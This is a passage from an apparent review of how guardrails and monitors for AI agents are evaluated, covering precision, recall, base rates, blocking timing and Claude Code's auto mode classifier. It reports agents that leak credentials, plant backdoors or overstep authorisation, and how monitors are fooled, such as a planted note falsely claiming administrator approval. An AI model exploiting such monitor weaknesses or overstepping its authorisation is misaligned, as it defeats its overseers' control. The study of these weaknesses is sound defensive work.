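Suppose the 1,000 calls came from 20 runs of 50 calls each, and the 50 violations fell in 10 of those runs, five in each. The guardrail blocked 10 violations, so its recall per call is 20%. An evaluator could instead measure recall per run, counting a run as caught if the guardrail blocked anything in it. Recall per run is 100% if the 10 blocks fell in 10 different runs, but only 20% if they fell in two.

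Scoring by run can hide missed violations. A run counts as caught even if the guardrail blocked only the last of five violations, after the other four had taken effect, or blocked a harmless call and let all five violations through. A guardrail that blocked 1% of calls at random would be credited with catching 39% of 50-call runs that contain violations. Scoring by run makes most sense when the first block ends the run or brings in a person who checks what has already happened.

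For harmless work, scoring by run is the stricter method, because one wrong block is enough to interrupt a run. If a guardrail wrongly blocks a share *f* of harmless calls and its errors are independent, the share of harmless *n*-call runs that it interrupts is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*:

| False positive rate per call | 10-call runs interrupted | 50-call runs interrupted | 200-call runs interrupted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
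| 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 18% |
| 1% | 10% | 39% | 87% |
| 5% | 40% | 92% | nearly 100% |

Wrong blocks are rarely independent, because an agent tends to repeat similar calls within a run. If each run has 50 calls and the guardrail wrongly blocks 1% of all calls, the share of interrupted runs could range from 1%, if every call in the affected runs is blocked, to 50%, if no run has more than one wrong block.

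Lin and colleagues avoid this uncertainty in DreamGuard by setting one of its thresholds on whole runs. They take the highest risk score in each safe run of a calibration set and choose a threshold that only a small share of those scores exceed.

### Blocks that come too late or too early

The usual run-level recall ignores timing. Lin and colleagues count a violating run as caught if DreamGuard holds or blocks an action at any step. They also report a stricter figure, the share of violating runs in which the first intervention came before the first hazardous step:

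| Guardrail and benchmark | Intervened at any step | Intervened before the hazardous step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama Guard 4, AgentDojo | 67.4% | 0.6% |
| Llama Guard 4, ASSE-Security | 42.7% | 5.7% |
| DreamGuard, ASSE-Security | 77.2% | 34.8% |
| DreamGuard, SafetyDrift | 96.3% | 96.3% |

(ASSE-Security contains runs with data leaks, credential abuse and similar risks. SafetyDrift contains runs in which risk builds up over several steps.)

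An operator needs a figure between these two. The stricter figure leaves out blocks of the hazardous action itself, just before it takes effect, though stopping such actions is a guardrail's purpose. The looser figure includes those blocks but also counts blocks that came too late. Llama Guard could therefore have stopped anywhere from almost none to about two-thirds of the AgentDojo violations in time. Reporting the share of runs stopped at or before the hazardous step would remove this uncertainty.

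A guardrail can also intervene early by luck, because one that interrupts nearly every run will usually do so before the hazard. When Lin and colleagues skipped DreamGuard's first training stage, the share of ASSE-Security violations that it interrupted early rose from 34.8% to 63.0%. But that version also interrupted 92.0% of the safe runs, compared with 9.8% for the full system.

Timing scores also need more detailed labels. On ASSE-Security, two annotators picked the same first hazardous step in 79.6% of cases and were within one step in 89.6%. When the record did not clearly show the first hazardous step, the researchers kept the run in the overall scores but left it out of the timing scores.

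Even rates in the same column of a table can have different denominators. On SafetyDrift, DreamGuard's early-intervention rate of 96.3% matches 26 of 27 runs. Five of the other guardrails have rates that are impossible with 27 runs but fit 31, such as 87.1% (27 of 31) and 16.1% (5 of 31). If this reading is right, DreamGuard missed 1 run of 27 and the next two best guardrails each missed 4 of 31, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

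The average lead time has a similar problem. Lin and colleagues define it over the runs in which the guardrail intervened early, so it can't be less than one step. Yet DreamGuard's published averages on three of the four benchmarks are between 0.27 and 0.61 steps. These averages probably include all violating runs, even those with no early intervention.

### Judging a finished run

A test on completed runs may not be a test of blocking at all. A model that reads a finished run can see what happened after the harmful action, while a runtime guardrail has to decide without that information. *StepGuard* contains separate scores for the two tasks. The table gives average F1 for its own model and two other trained classifiers, AgentDoG and TS-Guard:

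| Guardrail | F1 on completed runs | F1 on single steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AgentDoG | 77.8% | 61.1% |
| TS-Guard | 58.4% | 79.9% |
| StepGuard | 83.3% | 84.1% |

AgentDoG scores far higher than TS-Guard on completed runs but far lower on single steps. The difference between scoring runs and scoring steps may not explain the whole reversal, because the scores come from different benchmarks. *ToolSafe* built both single-step tests and also trained TS-Guard. Still, an operator who wants to block actions should give much more weight to the single-step scores.

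### Warnings and requests for approval

A guardrail's scores depend on how the evaluator counts warnings and requests for approval, as with the "verify" verdict in Shang and colleagues' test. *AgentTrust* describes four verdicts. "Allow" runs the action, "warn" runs it but shows a caution, "review" pauses it until a person decides, and "block" prevents it.

On a test set of 630 actions, AgentTrust with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as its judge had a false positive rate of 2.1% but hard-blocked no harmless actions. Both results are possible because the paper counts any verdict other than "allow" on a harmless action as a false positive. The set has 188 harmless actions, so 2.1% corresponds to 4 of them, which must have received a warning or gone to review. Which of the two happened matters to the user, because a review stops the action and a warning doesn't.

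For violations, the paper counts "review" as a catch and "warn" as a miss. AgentTrust's miss rate was 0.9%, or about 3 of 344. The right figure to compare this with is the 2.1%, because both take reviews into account. Comparing the 0.9% with the zero hard-blocks would count reviews that catch violations but ignore reviews that interrupt harmless work.

A made-up guardrail shows how large the effect can be. Suppose it gives these verdicts on the 1,000 calls:

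| | Block | Ask for approval | Warn | Allow |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 violations | 10 | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| 950 harmless calls | 0 | 30 | 20 | 900 |

Its scores depend on which verdicts count as a block:

| Counted as a block | Precision | Recall | False positive rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blocks only | 100% | 20% | 0% |
| Blocks and approval requests | 45% | 50% | 3.2% |
| Blocks, approval requests and warnings | 38% | 60% | 5.3% |

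A developer could combine the 50% recall from one row with the 0% false positive rate from another and wrongly conclude that one guardrail achieves both. Approval requests count as catches only if the person refuses the harmful ones.

The remaining 98 actions in AgentTrust's test set are labelled "warn". They count towards accuracy but not towards the false positive rate or the miss rate. The published accuracy of 98.3% implies 11 wrong verdicts, but the two error rates account for only 7. Each of the other 4 must be either a "warn" action that got a different verdict or a violation that AgentTrust sent to review when the correct verdict was "block".

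A count of hard-blocks can miss many interruptions. On another of the paper's test sets, an older DeepSeek judge gave 31.0% of the harmless actions a verdict other than "allow", but the paper reports no hard-blocks of harmless actions for any judge on any test set.

The paper calls never hard-blocking a harmless action a safety invariant, but no design can guarantee this because a guardrail cannot know for certain which actions are harmless. There were no hard-blocks among the 188 harmless actions tested, but the true rate could still be as high as 1.6%. The paper also reports no such blocks across 45,000 actions, but those come from a simulation that replays recorded verdicts, and the paper's three test sets together contain only 1,119 actions. Most of the 45,000 are therefore probably repeats, and some are violations, which can't be wrongly blocked.

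### Harm that the agent would have avoided anyway

When researchers test a guardrail on a live agent, the agent sometimes behaves safely without help. Lin and colleagues tested DreamGuard this way on 48 unsafe cases and reported a "safety rate" of 72.9% (35 of 48). With no guardrail, the rate was already 18.75% (9 of 48). In their tests on recorded runs, "safety rate" means recall, which would be zero without a guardrail.

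A fairer measure of what the guardrail contributed leaves out the nine cases that needed no blocking. If those nine stay safe in every test, DreamGuard prevented harm in 26 of the other 39 cases, or 67%. The correction is larger for weaker guardrails. AgentDoG had a safety rate of 31.25% but prevented harm in only 6 of the 39 cases, or 15%.

*StepGuard* makes the same correction by reporting its live test as a reduction. With its guardrail, the average success rate of attacks was 77.3% lower than without one, while the agent's score on ordinary tasks fell by 2.8 percentage points.

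### Attacks outside the scope

Researchers may also leave out violations that their guardrail cannot handle. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) describes a guardrail that runs each shell command in a disposable layer over the file system. It records which files the command reads and writes, holds back network requests, and makes the effects permanent only if a written policy permits them. Because it tracks where data has gone, it can let an agent upload a status report but block the same command after the agent has copied a confidential inventory into that report.

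The researchers replayed recorded runs from two benchmarks for coding agents. Tether blocked all 344 "in-scope" attacks, 199 from one benchmark and 145 from the other. It wrongly blocked something in 74 of 1,590 harmless runs, or 4.7%. They had excluded several kinds of run:

- runs that needed outside services they could not imitate
- runs they could not replay to the end, such as those in which the attack started only after the agent had finished
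- runs with background processes, database queries or other actions whose effects Tether does not model
- attacks that break no rule about files or network traffic, such as malicious changes to code that the agent has permission to edit

The paper does not give the number of excluded attacks, so readers can't calculate recall over all attacks. If 100 of the excluded attacks would have succeeded, recall would fall from 100% to 77%.

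According to the paper, 28.2% of runs on the first benchmark and 22.1% on the second would require a language model to read their content, and no formal guardrail could handle them. It is unclear whether these are percentages of all the runs that the team could replay or only of those outside the scope, and whether they include harmless runs. If they are percentages of all replayable attacks, Tether's recall could be at most 72% on the first benchmark and 78% on the second.

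Sistla and colleagues also tried a stricter policy that stops all background processes and database connections. It intercepted another 36.3% of runs on one benchmark and 71.5% on the other, counting a request to the user as an interception. The paper gives false positive rates only for the ordinary policy. Plenty of legitimate programming tasks use a database, so the stricter policy would probably interrupt many more of them.

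Restricting the scope is reasonable when the restriction depends on the type of action and not on the result. The 344 blocks are good evidence that Tether works on the attacks it was designed for, and an operator could use an LLM judge for the rest. But the evidence is somewhat weaker than 344 separate attacks would be, because 199 of them come from a benchmark with only four malicious goals.

The same restriction applies to the researchers' test with an AI attacker that tried to get past Tether. A language model checked each command the attacker proposed, and the software discarded any that were out of scope and prompted the attacker to try again. The attacker's success rate fell from 40% to 0% as the team fixed faults, but a real attacker could use the discarded commands.

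### One count, several percentages

The scope of a result is easier to check when the paper publishes the counts. AgentSpec, one of the systems that Li and colleagues compared with VIGIL, lets developers write rules that stop an action or ask the user about it. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AGENTSPEC*, gave a coding agent 750 risky instructions in 25 categories. The agent proposed to run code 422 times, and hand-written rules flagged 333 of those proposals. The paper states that AgentSpec prevents over 90% of unsafe executions, but only one of these denominators produces such a figure:

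| The 333 flagged proposals as a share of | Result |
| --- | --- |
| All 750 risky instructions | 44% |
| The 422 proposals to run code | 79% |
| 364 proposals, leaving out two categories with no flags | 91% |

Leaving out the two categories is reasonable because the researchers read the agent's code and found that it did not contain the bugs the instructions asked for. Of the 31 remaining unflagged proposals, 22 are in one category, side-channel vulnerabilities.

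However, a flag only paused the code for inspection. The researchers, acting as the user, then let 58 of the 333 flagged proposals through as harmless. AgentSpec and the user together stopped the other 275, or 76% of the 364. Excluding the 58 from the denominator as well raises the share to 90%. The paper does not report the precision of the rules, but it would be 275 out of 333, or 83%.

### When "precision" probably means recall

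Wang and colleagues also asked OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model, to write AgentSpec rules for a robot that does household tasks. The paper's abstract gives these rules a precision of 95.56% and a recall of 70.96%, but the two names appear to be the wrong way round. The rules therefore probably catch about 96% of the dangerous tasks, and about 29% of the tasks they stop are harmless. As printed, the figures would mean that the rules seldom stop harmless tasks but let 29% of the dangerous ones through.

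The team started with 250 dangerous tasks, used 25 as examples for o1 and tested the rules on the other 225. The main text describes 95.56% as the share of risky cases that the rules stopped, which matches 215 of 225 and is recall by the standard definition. The same column contains two other recall figures, the share of risky code caught (87.26%) and the share of traffic violations prevented (5 of 8).

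The other figure can't be recall on the same tasks, because no whole number out of 225 gives 70.96%. The researchers explain that they could calculate it because the benchmark also includes safe tasks, which are needed for precision but not for recall. If the rules stopped 88 safe tasks as well as the 215 dangerous ones, precision would be 215 out of 303, or 70.96%. The paper doesn't report the 88, so this is an inference from the match. A match this close would occur by chance about one time in 23.

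Some of the paper's text supports the other reading. It interprets the 70.96% as a sign that the rules miss some dangerous tasks, and gives examples, such as a rule that didn't check whether the robot was picking up a lighted candle. But it also describes a rule that banned all pouring, even to water a plant. A few rules like that could easily account for 88 wrong blocks.

F1 is 81% either way, so it can't be used to detect the swap, but the swap changes what an operator should do. If precision and recall are labeled correctly as published, an operator would add another layer to catch the dangerous tasks the rules miss. If the labels are reversed, the rules already stop nearly all the dangerous tasks in the test, and the operator should loosen the rules that block safe work.

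These two figures come from the 2025 version of *AgentSpec*. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2026) published the paper at the International Conference on Software Engineering in April 2026, and anyone quoting the figures should check the wording in that version first.

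## Will figures from a test hold in live use?

Precision usually drops when a guardrail moves from a test into live use, because violations are much rarer in live use. Even if the guardrail wrongly blocks the same share of harmless actions, it now sees many more of them for every violation, so most of its blocks may be wrong.

### Precision depends on the base rate

Suppose a guardrail judges *N* cases, and a share *b* of them are violations. It makes *N* × *b* × recall right blocks and *N* × (1 − *b*) × false positive rate wrong ones. Dividing the right blocks by all blocks cancels *N*:

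precision = *b* × recall / (*b* × recall + (1 − *b*) × false positive rate)

In *StepShield*, Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues (2026) tested monitors on 216 coding-agent runs that language models had written for the test. In half of them the agent went "rogue", for example by leaking credentials or planting a backdoor. In the other half it did the same tasks properly. An LLM judge built on GPT-4.1-mini, a 2025 model, flagged 95.4% of the rogue runs and 5.6% of the clean ones. StaticGuard, which compares each step with 847 text patterns, flagged 86.1% of the rogue runs and 77.8% of the clean ones.

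The formula gives their precision at other base rates:

| Share of runs that are rogue | LLM judge's precision | StaticGuard's precision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% (the test) | 94% | 53% |
| 8.1% | 60% | 9% |
| 1% | 15% | 1% |
| 0.1% | 1.7% | 0.1% |

If 100 of 100,000 runs are rogue, the judge flags about 95 of them, along with about 5,600 harmless runs.

Dividing recall by the false positive rate gives the factor by which a flag multiplies the odds that a run is rogue. This factor is 17 for the judge but only 1.1 for StaticGuard. When 8.1% of runs are rogue, a run that StaticGuard has flagged is 8.9% likely to be rogue. In the rogue runs it flagged, its first alert came on average five steps before the agent did anything wrong. Its recall of 86% is therefore very weak evidence of its ability to recognise a violation.

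Felicia and colleagues calculate precision on the assumption that 8.1% of runs are rogue, which is the share in a collection of 7,935 runs that they built to be realistic. But they chose how many harmless runs to include, so 8.1% doesn't measure how often real agents go rogue. An operator whose agents go rogue in 1% of runs should expect a quarter of the calculated precision.

Precision falls when attacks are rarer, even if recall is perfect. *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) describes a rule-based guardrail that blocked all 48 attacks in its test and 6 of 500 harmless calls (1.2%). Its precision on those 548 calls was 89%. With one attack per thousand calls, it would be 8%, or about 12 wrong blocks for each right one. Because recall is already perfect, only a lower false positive rate could raise precision at that attack rate.

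All six wrong blocks were legitimate database queries with an "OR" in their search conditions, which one rule treats as a sign of an attack. The false positive rate would be much higher than 1.2% for an operator whose agents write many such queries, and might be close to zero for one whose agents never touch a database. Yuan and colleagues suggest exempting particular tools from the rule. That would remove the false alarms, but an operator would need to check that it doesn't let real attacks through.

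Precision measured in a test may not hold in live use, where real cases may be more or less common. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) gives an example from outside AI agents, in which one detector ran on three pools of data. Real cases made up 100% and 82% of the first two pools, where the detector's precision averaged 95.5%. They made up 10.5% of the third, where its precision was 18.3%. The formula had predicted 17.7%, using the recall measured in the third pool and a false positive rate worked out in advance. Because the formula is plain arithmetic, the close match shows only that the false positive rate was stable enough for the prediction to work.

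Published tests of agent monitors rarely look like live traffic. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) audited eleven of them in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*. Where a test set contained both classes, attacks or other anomalies made up 16% to 86% of it, and none of the evaluations varied that share. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026), a detector of failed runs has a precision of 97% to 99%, but 87% of the runs in the test had failed, so flagging every run would have given a precision of 87%. The paper warns that most flags would be false alarms at realistic failure rates.

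The base rate can also change when the operator replaces the model behind the agent. In *LEANGUARD*'s runs without a guardrail, the judge flagged 14.4% and 15.4% of runs by the two smallest models, but only 5.1% to 7.6% of runs by the three larger ones. If those flags were all correct, StepShield's judge would have a precision of 76% with the model flagged most often and 48% with the model flagged least often, purely because the second model commits fewer violations. Larger models don't always commit fewer violations, though. On the paper's prompt-injection benchmark, direct attacks succeeded 46.7% of the time against the smallest model and 74.4% of the time against a model more than ten times its size.

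### A test with no wrong blocks

Perfect precision on a test may not hold in live use either. Suppose a guardrail blocks 20% of the violations in a test and none of the 500 harmless calls. By the formula for zero observed errors, its false positive rate could still be as high as 0.6%. At that rate, in 100,000 live calls that include 100 violations, it would correctly block 20 calls and wrongly block about 600, for a precision of about 3%.

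Low recall reduces live precision further, because the guardrail makes fewer correct blocks for the same number of wrong ones. With 95% recall and the same false positive rate, live precision would be about 14%.

To reach 90% precision in live use, the guardrail with 20% recall could wrongly block only about one harmless call in 45,000. To show a rate this low with 95% confidence, a developer would need to test about 135,000 harmless calls with no wrong blocks. It is usually easier to run the guardrail on live traffic without letting it block anything and review the calls it would have blocked.

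One judge in *StepShield*, built on OpenAI's o4-mini, flagged 88% of the rogue runs and one of the 108 clean ones, for a precision of 99%. Felicia and colleagues recommend it where false alarms cause serious problems. But one false alarm in 108 clean runs is compatible with an underlying false-alarm rate from about 0.2% to 5%. If one run in a thousand is rogue in live use, precision could be anywhere from 2% to 35%.

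### Recall depends on the kinds of violation

Overall recall depends on the mix of violations, because it is an average of the recall for each kind, weighted by that kind's share of all violations. A change in the base rate alone does not affect it, because recall is calculated only from violations.

Ray tested Llama Guard 3 on two datasets. It caught 85% of the violations in a small hand-made set of tool calls, but only 54% of the attack instructions from AgentDojo. Its recall would be 82% if nine in ten violations in live use were of the first kind, and 57% if nine in ten were of the second. The false positive rate was almost the same on both sets, 9% and 10%, so an operator watching for false alarms would not have noticed the difference.

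A guardrail may handle new services better than new types of attack. *AgentRedBench* (2026) tests a guardrail against attacks on agents that use workplace software. The guardrail caught 99.2% of attacks through four services, including Slack and Salesforce, that its developers had left out of training. When they instead left out one of the three types of attack, it caught only 82% to 89% of that type. The higher figure is a fair guide for an operator who adds a new service, but not for one who expects new types of attack. Results from the 48 attacks that Yuan and colleagues used have the same limit, because those attacks follow documented techniques. The researchers warn that their rules may miss unseen variants.

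Attackers can also change their methods once they know there is a guardrail. Ray added a short note to 35 violations claiming that an administrator had already approved them, and changed nothing else. The note raised the miss rates of eight of eleven LLM judges by 20 to 60 percentage points. Gemma 2 9B's rose from 23% to 80%. For the other three judges, including two Claude models, the change could be due to chance. A test without such notes would have overstated the recall of most of these judges wherever an attacker can write part of what the judge reads.

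The false positive rate can vary with the cases even more than recall does. Abbasi and colleagues tested AlignmentCheck, a monitor prompt released by Meta that asks a language model whether each action serves the user's goal. They ran it with Claude Sonnet 5.5 on finished runs from two benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Recall | False positive rate | Precision if 2% of runs are attacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
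| AgentDojo | 88.3% | 3.8% | 32% |
| AgentDrift | 87.4% | 31.3% | 5% |

Recall barely changed, but false alarms were eight times as common on AgentDrift. One reason may be that more than a quarter of its harmless runs are classed as "hard negatives" rather than ordinary harmless runs. A simpler detector in the same study flagged 12% of the ordinary harmless runs and 39% of the hard ones. At the same 2% attack rate, its precision would be 12% if all harmless runs were ordinary and 4% if all were hard. Meta had also evaluated the prompt on AgentDojo, so the better result there may be somewhat inflated.

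Trained detectors did worse on unfamiliar data. After training on AgentDrift, the simpler detector caught 77% of the attacks in that benchmark's test set and flagged 19% of the harmless runs. On AgentDojo it flagged 22.5% of the hijacked runs and 22.4% of the harmless ones, so it no longer distinguished between them. Another detector's false positive rate on AgentDrift rose from 4.5% to 74% when the researchers hid the names of the tools. Something similar could happen when a company gives its agents new tools.

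A second set of results in *StepShield* shows how uncertain its 60% precision figure is. On 1,278 other runs, the same GPT-4.1-mini judge had a recall of about 62% and a false positive rate of 36.4%. At a base rate of 8.1%, those rates would give a precision of 13%. While the judge's false positive rate rose, that of StaticGuard, which matches text patterns, fell from 77.8% to 18.6%, so the judge's rate on these runs was about twice StaticGuard's.

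Felicia and colleagues prefer the 216 runs because the patterns' developers had worked with the templates for the other 1,278. That is a good reason to distrust StaticGuard's better score, but it doesn't explain why the judge did so much worse. An operator can't know which set is closer to the company's own traffic.

### What an agent does after a block

The calculations so far have treated the agent's actions as fixed, but in live use a block changes what the agent does next. In *OSGuard*, for example, the agent receives an explanation of each block and may propose up to two more actions from the same point. The benchmark's single-action scores cover only the guardrail's verdict on each action, not what the agent proposes after a block.

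Ray proves that recorded runs are not enough to determine how well a guardrail will do in this situation. The proof uses two imaginary agents that each make two calls and behave identically without a guardrail. For example, the first call might be a violation 20% of the time and the second always harmless. If a guardrail blocks the first call, one agent makes a harmless second call, while the other attempts a violation half of the time.

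Recordings made without a guardrail look the same for both agents, and so do a judge's scores on them, so someone who has only the recordings and scores can't tell which agent they have. But the second agent needs more blocking. The judge in Ray's example gives every call the same score, so the only way to stop all violations is to block every call that might be one. For the first agent, that means blocking the first call, which stops an average of 0.8 harmless calls per run. For the second, it means blocking both calls, which stops an average of 1.3.

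Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AGENT-RISK*, measured how much this matters for a real agent. They logged 7,200 runs of a command-line agent without a guardrail, then predicted the effect of two guardrails that refuse risky calls and let the agent try again. A run counts as harmful if the agent broke a rule of the test environment.

| | Looser guardrail | Stricter guardrail |
| --- | --- | --- |
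| Harmful runs without a guardrail | 34.5% | 34.5% |
| Predicted, if a block ended the run | 24.5% | 10.0% |
| Predicted, after rerunning from each block | 27.9% | 15.8% |
| Measured with the guardrail active | 28.8% | 16.5% |

The looser guardrail appeared to prevent 29% of harmful runs when each block was counted as the end of the run. In live runs it prevented 16%, because some agents went on to do harm after being blocked.

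The third row shows a practical remedy. The researchers had saved the state of the test environment before every high-scoring call, so they could restart each blocked run at the block and let the agent respond to the refusal. Once the log existed, these reruns took 15% of the agent calls needed to test both guardrails live, and the predictions were within one percentage point of the live results. This would be harder for an agent that sends emails or moves money, because the outside world can't be restored to a saved state.

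Ray also ran an agent with and without a guardrail on 389 matched pairs of tasks and prompt-injection attacks. The agent used a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, and two guardrails used a 3B and a 7B model from the same family as judges:

| Guardrail | Attack succeeded only without it | Attack succeeded only with it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3B judge | 34 | 5 |
| 7B judge | 29 | 22 |

Ray interprets the last column as attacks that worked because the guardrail steered the agent onto a vulnerable path. Some of them may have worked by chance, because the same agent with no guardrail fell for 45 attacks in one round of these 389 cases and 38 in another. Running the agent twice without a guardrail and comparing the results case by case would show how many such reversals to expect. Chance could explain the 7B judge's advantage, but not the 3B judge's.

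In a larger test of 949 cases, the 3B judge blocked 78% of all calls and also reduced the agent's task success from 25.4% to 18.0%. On the office tasks in that test, no attack succeeded even without a guardrail, but the judge still blocked 85% of the calls and task success fell from 26.4% to 16.3%.

Agents often fail to recover from a block. In *AgentGuard* (2026), three reviewers assessed a guardrail's effect on 300 coding-agent runs and found that 55 had lost harmless work. The paper describes the main remaining problem as agents abandoning feasible tasks after a block.

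### When blocking helps the agent finish its task

A block can also make an agent more successful. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) tested this in *Reason Less, Verify More*, using the airline tasks in τ²-bench. The airline's booking software carries out any well-formed request, even one that the airline's written policy forbids. If an agent cancels a booking it should have left alone, the software returns no error message, but the database is now wrong and the task fails.

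The researchers added four checks in ordinary code that look up the booking before the agent changes anything. If the change would break the policy, the check blocks it and sends the agent the reason. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, task success rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, based on 250 runs without the checks and 250 with them. Repeating the experiment with new random seeds and three times as many runs gave almost the same gain, from 30.8% to 43.1%. Most of the improvement came on the 26 tasks where a check blocked something. Success on those tasks rose from 13.8% to 33.1%.

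The block may not account for all of the gain, because the agent also receives the reason for it, and the team did not test blocking without a reason. The gain also depends on the software allowing forbidden changes. In the benchmark's retail tasks, where the shop's software already refuses many of these changes, success fell from 62.5% to 57.8%, a difference that could be due to chance. Even in the airline tasks, some agents could not use the feedback. On one task, the agent kept running into the same block and failed all five attempts.

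Reddy and colleagues also report precision separately for each check, including one that they left out of the final four. A check for forbidden cancellations was right in all 161 of its blocks, while a check on baggage changes was right in only 2 of 42. Precision across all five checks was 80%, and reporting only that figure would have hidden that the baggage check was nearly always wrong. The cancellation check was the only one whose removal lowered task success.

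In these figures, a block counts as right if the benchmark's reference solution also avoids the blocked call, so blocking an unnecessary but permitted change would count as right too. The paper reports no recall for any of the checks. Task success is partial evidence of how many violations the checks miss, since an unblocked violation usually makes the final database wrong, but an agent can fail for many other reasons.

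### How misses add up

A miss rate that sounds tolerable for one violation can be serious over a long run. If a guardrail misses a share *m* of violations and its misses are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* violations gets through is 1 − (1 − *m*)^*n*:

| Miss rate | 1 violation | 3 violations | 10 violations | 25 violations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 1% | 3% | 10% | 22% |
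| 5% | 5% | 14% | 40% | 72% |
| 17% | 17% | 43% | 84% | 99% |

A guardrail that misses 17% of single violations has an 84% chance of letting at least one through when there are ten. The column for three violations applies to a persistent agent under the retry rule in *OSGuard*. If the agent proposes a new version of the same violation after each block, it has three attempts at each point, and the same guardrail lets one through 43% of the time.

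Most calls are not violations, and Ray gives a version of the formula that allows for this. If each call independently has a probability *b* of being a violation, and the guardrail's miss rate is *m*, the chance that at least one violation gets through in *n* calls is 1 − (1 − *bm*)^*n*. If 5% of calls are violations and the guardrail misses 17% of them, a 50-call run has a 35% chance of containing a missed violation. With one violation per thousand calls, the chance is under 1% per run, but a company making 100,000 calls a day should still expect about 17 misses a day.

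That expected number is the same whether or not the misses are independent, but independence affects how the misses are spread over runs. The misses may not be independent. An agent that gets a forbidden command past the guardrail once will probably get the same command past it again. An LLM judge that mistakes an earlier remark by the user for permission may keep doing so for the rest of the run. In the extreme case, where the guardrail misses either all ten violations in a run or none of them, the chance that at least one passes is only 17%, but whenever one passes, the other nine pass too.

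Dependence can also make the risk higher than the formula suggests. An agent or attacker that learns from each block may find a version that works, so later attempts are more likely to succeed than the first. If the misses are spread as evenly as possible, with one or two in every run of ten violations, the chance that at least one of the ten passes is 100%.

Violations also tend to cluster. Zhao, Xu and colleagues had one agent work on a task and a second continue from the files the first left behind. Both agents broke the rules in four times as many runs as would be expected if their violations were independent. A company could therefore have many runs with no violations and a few with many.

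An evaluator can avoid assuming that misses are independent by counting the runs in which any violation got through. Ray shows how to set a guardrail's threshold so that the expected share of such runs stays below a chosen limit, however the misses cluster within a run. The method requires test runs that are typical of live ones, including in how the agent reacts to being blocked.

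## Why has one guardrail been reported to miss from 7% to 81% of dangerous actions?

The guardrail is Claude Code's auto mode, and its reported miss rates vary mostly because evaluators chose different actions to test. Auto mode missed 7% of the synthetic attacks that an outside company inserted into real coding sessions, and 81% of dangerous actions when researchers made ordinary maintenance requests deliberately ambiguous. The evaluators also used different labels, units and versions of auto mode, and several of them measured only misses.

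### The two stages and the March results

Auto mode approves some routine actions, such as reading files, without running its classifier. For most other actions, the classifier's first stage outputs only "yes" or "no" and is instructed to lean towards blocking. If it flags an action, a second stage receives the same material and reasons step by step before deciding. Before the agent reads web pages, files and other material, a separate program scans them for planted instructions and adds a warning if it finds any.

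Anthropic published these results in March 2026, when the classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6:

| | Harmless calls blocked (10,000 real calls) | Overeager actions missed (52 real actions) | Data leaks missed (1,000 synthetic attempts) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

(An overeager action is one in which the agent is trying to help but goes beyond what the user authorised, for example by using a password it happened to find.)

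The second stage cleared about 810 of the 850 harmless calls that the first had flagged. It also cleared 39 of the 982 leaks that the first stage had caught, and about one in nine of the overeager actions. Whether this is a good trade depends on how rare violations are. The second stage prevents about 780 wrong blocks for each extra miss if one call in 1,000 is an overeager action, but only about 77 if one in 100 is. According to Anthropic, a wrong block usually means a single retry for the agent, so the trade looks sensible when a missed violation would do little harm and poor when it could destroy a production database.

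The 17% corresponds to 9 misses out of 52. With so few actions, Wilson's formula gives a 95% range of about 9% to 30%. (The 6.6% does not match any whole number out of 52. Anthropic may have averaged several runs, but it doesn't explain the figure.)

Anthropic collected the 52 actions from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or a later check had flagged it. The set therefore leaves out overeager actions that nobody noticed. If those are harder for a classifier to recognise, the true miss rate is higher than 17%. Anthropic also used this test set to tune the first stage and to decide what the classifier should read, so the results are probably a little better than they would be on new actions.

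Reducing missed violations usually means blocking more legitimate actions, as one design that Anthropic rejected shows. When the classifier read only the agent's tool calls, without the user's messages, it missed fewer violations than any other version but also blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

The 0.4% is more precise, with a range of about 0.3% to 0.5%, but Anthropic doesn't explain how it determined that the 10,000 calls were harmless. If it assumed so, some of the 40 or so blocks may have been correct. It also doesn't state whether the 10,000 include calls that skip the classifier. If half of them skipped it, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.8% of the harmless calls it checked.

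Anthropic does not report precision, which depends on how common violations are. At the March error rates, precision would be about 17% if one call in 1,000 were a violation and 68% if one in 100 were.

A count of blocks can't fill this gap. About 10% of sessions at Gusto, a payroll software company, include a block, and Anthropic presents this as evidence that auto mode is "doing real work". But at a false positive rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 harmless calls has a 10% chance of at least one wrong block if the errors are independent. Gusto could see the same figure even if every block were wrong.

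### Deliberately ambiguous requests

Ji, Li and colleagues published the first independent test in April 2026, in *Measuring the Permission Gate*. They wrote 128 requests for four kinds of maintenance work, such as cancelling old computing jobs or deleting old code branches. The requests varied in how specific they were, how many items they covered and whether they concerned production systems. In one, the user asks the agent to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" on a system that also holds similarly named jobs the agent must leave alone.

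For each request, a fixed rule determined which items the user had authorised, based on the ticket number, the owner and the environment. Claude Opus then read each action that changed something and judged whether it affected anything else. The results were:

| | Violations blocked | Violations missed | Harmless actions blocked | Harmless actions allowed | Miss rate | False positive rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
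| All 253 actions | 27 | 115 | 22 | 89 | 81.0% | 19.8% |
| The 160 that reached the classifier | 27 | 64 | 22 | 47 | 70.3% | 31.9% |

Over a third of the actions never reached the classifier, because auto mode approves some categories of action without running it. Those actions included 51 violations, all of which went ahead.

Auto mode blocked 19.0% of the violations and 19.8% of the harmless actions, so overall it did no better than blocking at random. Its precision was 55%, in a test where 56% of the actions were violations. Its results varied widely between tasks. When the task was to cancel jobs, auto mode blocked 47% of the violations and 11% of the harmless actions, so it could distinguish between them. Another task accounted for 84 of the 142 violations, and auto mode missed 78 of those.

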